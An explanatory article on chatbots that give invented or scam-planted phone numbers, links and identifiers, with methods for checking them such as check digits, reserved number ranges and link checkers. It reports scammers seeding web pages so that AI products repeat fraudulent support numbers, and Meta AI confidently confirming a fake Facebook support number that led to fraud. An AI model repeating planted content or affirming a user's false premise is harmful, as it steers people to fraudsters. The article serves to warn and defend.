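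The largest campaign came to light in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, who found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. This appears to be the campaign that the firm Vigilance Security named "Dark Sourcery". Thousands of new posts appeared every day, and AI products could still get the numbers from archived copies after websites removed the originals.

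None of these reports shows how often a chatbot gives a planted number. The figure of 374 counts the brands the scammers targeted, not the customers who received a false number. Gizmodo ran a few tests after Aurascape's report and did not get a planted number.

The data on shopping websites is better. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi that covered about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, including fake shops and sellers of counterfeit goods, in 15% of its answers, compared with 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that showed one and warned against it in only 9%.

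Google and OpenAI did not treat the Israeli researchers' findings as security flaws. Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its vulnerability rewards program. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary. The company could still have checked the pages the researchers had documented, although the variation does make a particular answer hard to reproduce. Most of the affected brands the researchers contacted said the problem was not their responsibility because nobody had broken into their systems.

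Perplexity may have become more cautious. When Gizmodo asked for Emirates' number, Perplexity declined to give one, explained that many of the numbers online were unreliable, and directed the reporter to the airline's website.

A confidence threshold would not reliably catch a number that a scammer has planted on a web page. A model copying that number can assign high probability to every digit, and it may give the same number each time. Software that inserts the number directly from the page would also reproduce it exactly. Comparing several pages may not help either, because scammers post the same number on many of them.

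A trusted directory helps because posting a number elsewhere on the web does not add it to the directory. A database that anyone can edit is less safe than one whose operator verifies each change. A company could maintain a verified list for 374 large brands by hand. Covering small businesses would be much harder, and Podqi found that smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to scam sites.

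## Checking an identifier before it is used

Few small businesses appear on a verified list, so someone who gets a bakery's phone number from a chatbot usually has to check it. Five checks, in rising order of strength, apply to most identifiers:

1. The string is well formed: it has the right length and characters, and valid check digits if its system uses them.
2. It lies in a range that the numbering authority has assigned.
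3. It exists, meaning that it reaches a working line, page, record or account.
4. It belongs to the entity the user asked about.
5. It is current.

The wrong numbers for Harrow Lane Bakery are all well formed. The confabulated 555-0174 fails the existence check only if nobody has that number. The florist's 555-0117 exists, so the error appears only when someone checks whose number it is. An old directory would list 555-0163 as the bakery's, and only a newer source would show that it no longer is. The fraudster's 555-0188 rings and appears on a dozen pages under the bakery's name, like the planted numbers that Globes described. Only a source that the fraudster can't edit would show that the number is wrong.

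### What software can check

The table shows how far a program can carry out each check without a person's help:

| Identifier | Well formed | Assigned range | Exists | Belongs to the entity | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Yes | Yes | Partly, through paid lookup services | Partly | Partly |
| Street address | Partly | Yes, by postal code | Yes, if the country has a postal address list | Partly | Partly |
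| Web address | Yes | Yes, by domain | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| DOI | Yes | Yes, by prefix | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| ISBN | Yes | Yes, by publisher | Mostly | Yes | Rarely matters |
| Bank account number (IBAN) | Yes | Yes, by bank | Only through a bank | Only through a bank | Only through a bank |
| Package name | Yes | No ranges | Yes | Partly | Yes |

In the last two columns, "partly" means that a program can compare the string with a website or directory, but the result is only as reliable as that source. DOIs and ISBNs (the numbers that identify books) are easier to check because their records include a title and usually an author. An ISBN also stays with its edition permanently. To check who owns an account, some banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the account before sending a payment.

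A range check is easy and occasionally enough to show that an identifier is invalid. According to Somos' *What are Closed Toll Free NPA NXX Codes*, North America uses seven toll-free codes, from 800 to 888, while 822 is reserved for future growth. A chatbot that gives a firm's helpline as an 822 number must therefore be wrong. *Decoding Complexity* (2025), a paper on detecting sensitive data, gives a similar rule for US Social Security numbers, which can't begin with 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999.

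### The arithmetic of check digits

The final digit of an ISBN helps to pick up mistakes in the other twelve, as *How to check that an ISBN is correct* (2012) explains. To test a 13-digit ISBN, multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results. The total must be a multiple of 10:

d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ + 3d₄ + … + 3d₁₂ + d₁₃ = a multiple of 10

The International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017) has the ISBN 978-92-95055-12-4, which works out as follows:

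| Digit | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 9 | 21 | 8 | 27 | 2 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The products add up to 130, a multiple of 10, so the ISBN passes. Without the final 4 they add up to 126, so no other final digit would pass. A random final digit therefore passes one time in ten.

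The rule catches every error in a single digit. It also catches most swaps of neighboring digits, but misses swaps of digits that differ by 5. For example, writing 90555 instead of 95055 in this ISBN raises the total to 140, which also passes.

Payment card numbers follow the Luhn rule. A checker doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10, so a random string of digits passes one time in ten.

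An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, has a stricter test. The IBAN consists of a country code, two check digits and the account details, up to 34 characters, according to *IBAN Validation & Calculation*. To check it, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A = 10, B = 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1, and about one random string in 97 passes. A program can also reject an IBAN of the wrong length, because SWIFT's *IBAN Registry* (2024) gives the format for each country.

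| Identifier | Required result | Random strings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| ISBN-13 | Multiple of 10 | 10% |
| Payment card (Luhn) | Multiple of 10 | 10% |
| ISSN, the number of a journal | Multiple of 11 | 9% |
| IBAN | Remainder of 1 after division by 97 | 1% |
| Phone number or DOI | No check digit | 100% |

A North American phone number has no check digit that could expose an invented number. All ten digits go to the area code and the local number, according to NANPA, which administers the system. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to extract personal details from GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older open model. In an average run, the model produced 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, and only 15 matched numbers in the training data. Some of the other 924 may belong to people who do not appear in that data.

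### What a valid check digit is worth

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 ISBNs, of which 60 are right and 40 are invented, with random final digits. A check-digit test rejects about 36 of the invented ones, so about 94% of the remaining ISBNs are right. But if the model computes a valid check digit for each invented ISBN, the test rejects none of them and the share stays at 60%.

Check-digit rules are hard for models to learn from examples alone. Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network on records from a Norwegian test registry and used it to generate 20,772 different national ID numbers. Over 98% contained a valid birth date, but only 169 had the right two check digits. Each check digit comes from a separate modulo-11 calculation, so random guessing would get both right about once in 121 attempts,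 or in about 171 of these numbers. The network had learned the date format but apparently nothing about how the check digits are calculated.

A current model can apply a check-digit rule once it has been given a description of the rule. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 plain-language descriptions of ten newly invented check-digit rules and asked it to write the weights of a small network to apply each one. All ten networks were exact on the first attempt. *Spec2Weights* also proves that training on examples gives a network very little information about which Luhn-type rule to learn, which helps explain the Norwegian result.

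It is safer to treat a valid check digit as only weak evidence that an identifier is real. The rules for ISBNs and card numbers are widely published, and a model that can run code needs only a few lines to apply them, though a chatbot may not do so every time someone asks for an ISBN.

A check digit also can't reveal that an ISBN belongs to a different book, because every real ISBN passes the check. In 978-1-86197-876-9, an example from ISBN Information, the digits 86197 identify the publisher and 876 identifies the book. Three digits allow only 1,000 books under that publisher's code. A model that recalled the code, invented the next three digits and computed the check digit could easily produce the ISBN of another of the publisher's books.

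An invalid check digit is much stronger evidence, though a few real books have one because the publisher added 1 to its previous ISBN.

### Comparing the record with the request

Readers can check a reference by opening the DOI's record and comparing its title, authors and year with what the model gave. Checking one field at a time isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found invented references that put a nonexistent title in a real journal or conference, combined surnames from the right research area into a false author list, or slightly reworded a real paper's title.

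Many programs now do this comparison, and *HALLMARK* (2026) offers 2,526 reference-list entries for testing them. It reports that ICLR, a leading AI conference, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and that the checker had a significant rate of false alarms. The conference rejected papers only after confirming that a reference was invented. Researchers may also skip the check. In a survey that Rao and colleagues cite, 87% said they always verify references from AI, yet 42% said they copy reference entries without checking them.

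For software packages, a partial check of ownership is the attestation, a signed record of which publisher a file came from. PyPI shows one on its *deadlink* (2026) page, for example. An attestation can show that a file did not come from a project's usual publisher, but it can't show that the user has the wrong project, because an attacker can sign a malicious package too. Many legitimate packages have no attestation, so a missing one is only weak evidence of a problem.

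### Correcting links before the answer goes out

Rao and colleagues tested whether models could check their own links with urlhealth, a free tool of 83 lines of Python. The tool requests an address and sorts it into one of four groups:

| Response | Classification |
|---|---|
| 200 (success) | Live |
| 404 (no such page), with an archived copy | Dead |
| 404, with no archived copy | Likely hallucinated |
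| Any other code, or no connection | Unknown |

Like any test based on status codes, the rules on PyPI's *urlhealth* page pass a missing page that returns 200. They also fail to flag invented domains, because the tool can't connect to an unregistered domain and classes the address as unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered the same 435 questions from ExpertQA with the tool available. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search and check links in the same turn, while Gemini had to write its answer before checking the links. The models could replace bad links over several rounds, and Claude typically took four rounds while the others took two.

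| Model | Not resolving before | Not resolving after | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were likely hallucinated and another 0.6% were dead, a total of 2.4%. This is higher than the 0.6% that failed to resolve after correction, probably because the 2.4% covers every address GPT-5.1 proposed, including those it later replaced. According to the paper's appendix, the post-correction figure refers to final answers.

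That explanation does not fit Claude's results well. About 0.5% of all the addresses Claude proposed were dead or likely hallucinated, compared with 0.8% of those in its final answers. For both figures to be right, Claude would have had to keep nearly all the broken addresses while dropping more than 1,500 others. The paper does not resolve this discrepancy. Even if 2.4% is the right figure for GPT-5.1, the fall from 16.0% is large.

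Some of the improvement with urlhealth could have come from GPT-5.1 choosing fewer and better pages, rather than from checking links. In the main ExpertQA test, the model supplied 46.4 URLs per question, most of them probably straight from its search results. With urlhealth it proposed 11.1. A run with the same instructions but no link checker would have separated the two effects.

The unknown links matter more than the remaining confirmed failures. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unknown links from the main test in a real browser, 11% were dead (8.5% for Claude, 11.0% for GPT-5.1 and 13.5% for Gemini). If the same shares apply here, dead links in the unknown group make up another 1.4–2.2% of each model's links. The true failure rate after correction is probably closer to 2% than to the published figures of under 1%.

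A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse in a preliminary run. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary software delete flagged links, so the result does not depend on the model removing them.

### A live page can still be the wrong page

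Checking addresses would not catch all five kinds of invented citation that Ansari found in the NeurIPS papers, although Rao and colleagues write that it would. One of the five is a working identifier attached to the wrong paper, and that paper's address loads normally.

In the Podqi test that Landymore reports, questions about a brand's regional website were among the most likely to bring up a risky site. A link checker would pass nearly all such sites, since a fake shop has to load normally to take customers' money.

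The safest way to check who owns a contact detail is to compare it with one that the supposed owner provides. A bank's customer can use the number on the back of their card. For a bakery, a receipt, the sign in the window or the shop's own website is better than a search for the number, because that search also finds pages written by fraudsters.

### Asking a chatbot to confirm a number

A chatbot's confirmation of a phone number adds little, and can do harm, if the model has no reliable source for the number. In 2024, for example, Meta AI mistakenly confirmed a fake Facebook support number for Dave Gaudreau, a former provincial politician in Manitoba, Canada, who needed help moving Facebook to a new phone. According to heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, he trusted the answer because it came from Meta's own assistant inside the Facebook app.

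Gaudreau called and installed an app as instructed. The scammers then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but his bank blocked the purchase. PayPal refunded the $500.

Meta offered users no phone support, so the assistant could have answered correctly without knowing anything about that number. Instead, it repeated the question's premise more confidently. Willison (2024) argues that no number of disclaimers would prevent this kind of misunderstanding, which is especially likely when the chatbot carries the company's name.

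The value of a "yes" depends on how often the chatbot also gives one for wrong numbers. Suppose it confirms 95% of right numbers and 80% of wrong ones, and a number has a 50% chance of being right. After a "yes", the chance is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

A user can test whether a chatbot's confirmations are reliable by asking about a number that can't be right. If the chatbot confirms that Harrow Lane Bakery's number is 555-0142, which the user made up, its other confirmations are very little evidence that a number is correct.

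Asking a model repeated questions helped Agrawal and colleagues spot invented titles, but this would probably work less well for a small firm's number. Asking the model for a correction is no safer. In an early case that Rao and colleagues cite, ChatGPT gave five nonexistent medical papers with PubMed numbers that led to unrelated papers. When the researchers asked again, it repeated the titles with new years and new PubMed numbers, which were also wrong.

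If the chatbot can search, it is more useful to ask for the page that lists the number, then open that page and check who runs the site.

### When only a sample is wanted

Sometimes a user needs only a realistic string, for a form, a story or a software test. Taking it from a reserved range removes the risk that it will reach somebody. In North America, the numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 stay out of service so that entertainment and advertising can use them, according to NANPA's *555 Line Numbers*. The rest of the 555 block is less safe because two of its numbers are in use, including 555-1212 for directory assistance, and NANPA could assign others. Somos lists 800-555-0199 and 888-555-0199 as toll-free numbers that films and television use.

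Other countries have their own ranges. Vonage's *Phone numbers fact or fiction* points to number blocks that regulators have set aside in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia. For web and email addresses, example.com, example.net and example.org are permanently reserved for documentation, so nobody can register them.

Developers can also check whether a phone number falls in a reserved range. If a chatbot gives 555-0174 as a real shop's number, a program can reject it without looking anything up.

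A made-up string that passes the format check is not a safe substitute, because it may match a real identifier. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes software that replaces personal details in prompts with realistic fakes, including US bank routing numbers with valid check digits. Its sample routing number, 021000021, passes because the weighted digits add up to 30, a multiple of 10, but it is also a real routing number of JPMorgan Chase.
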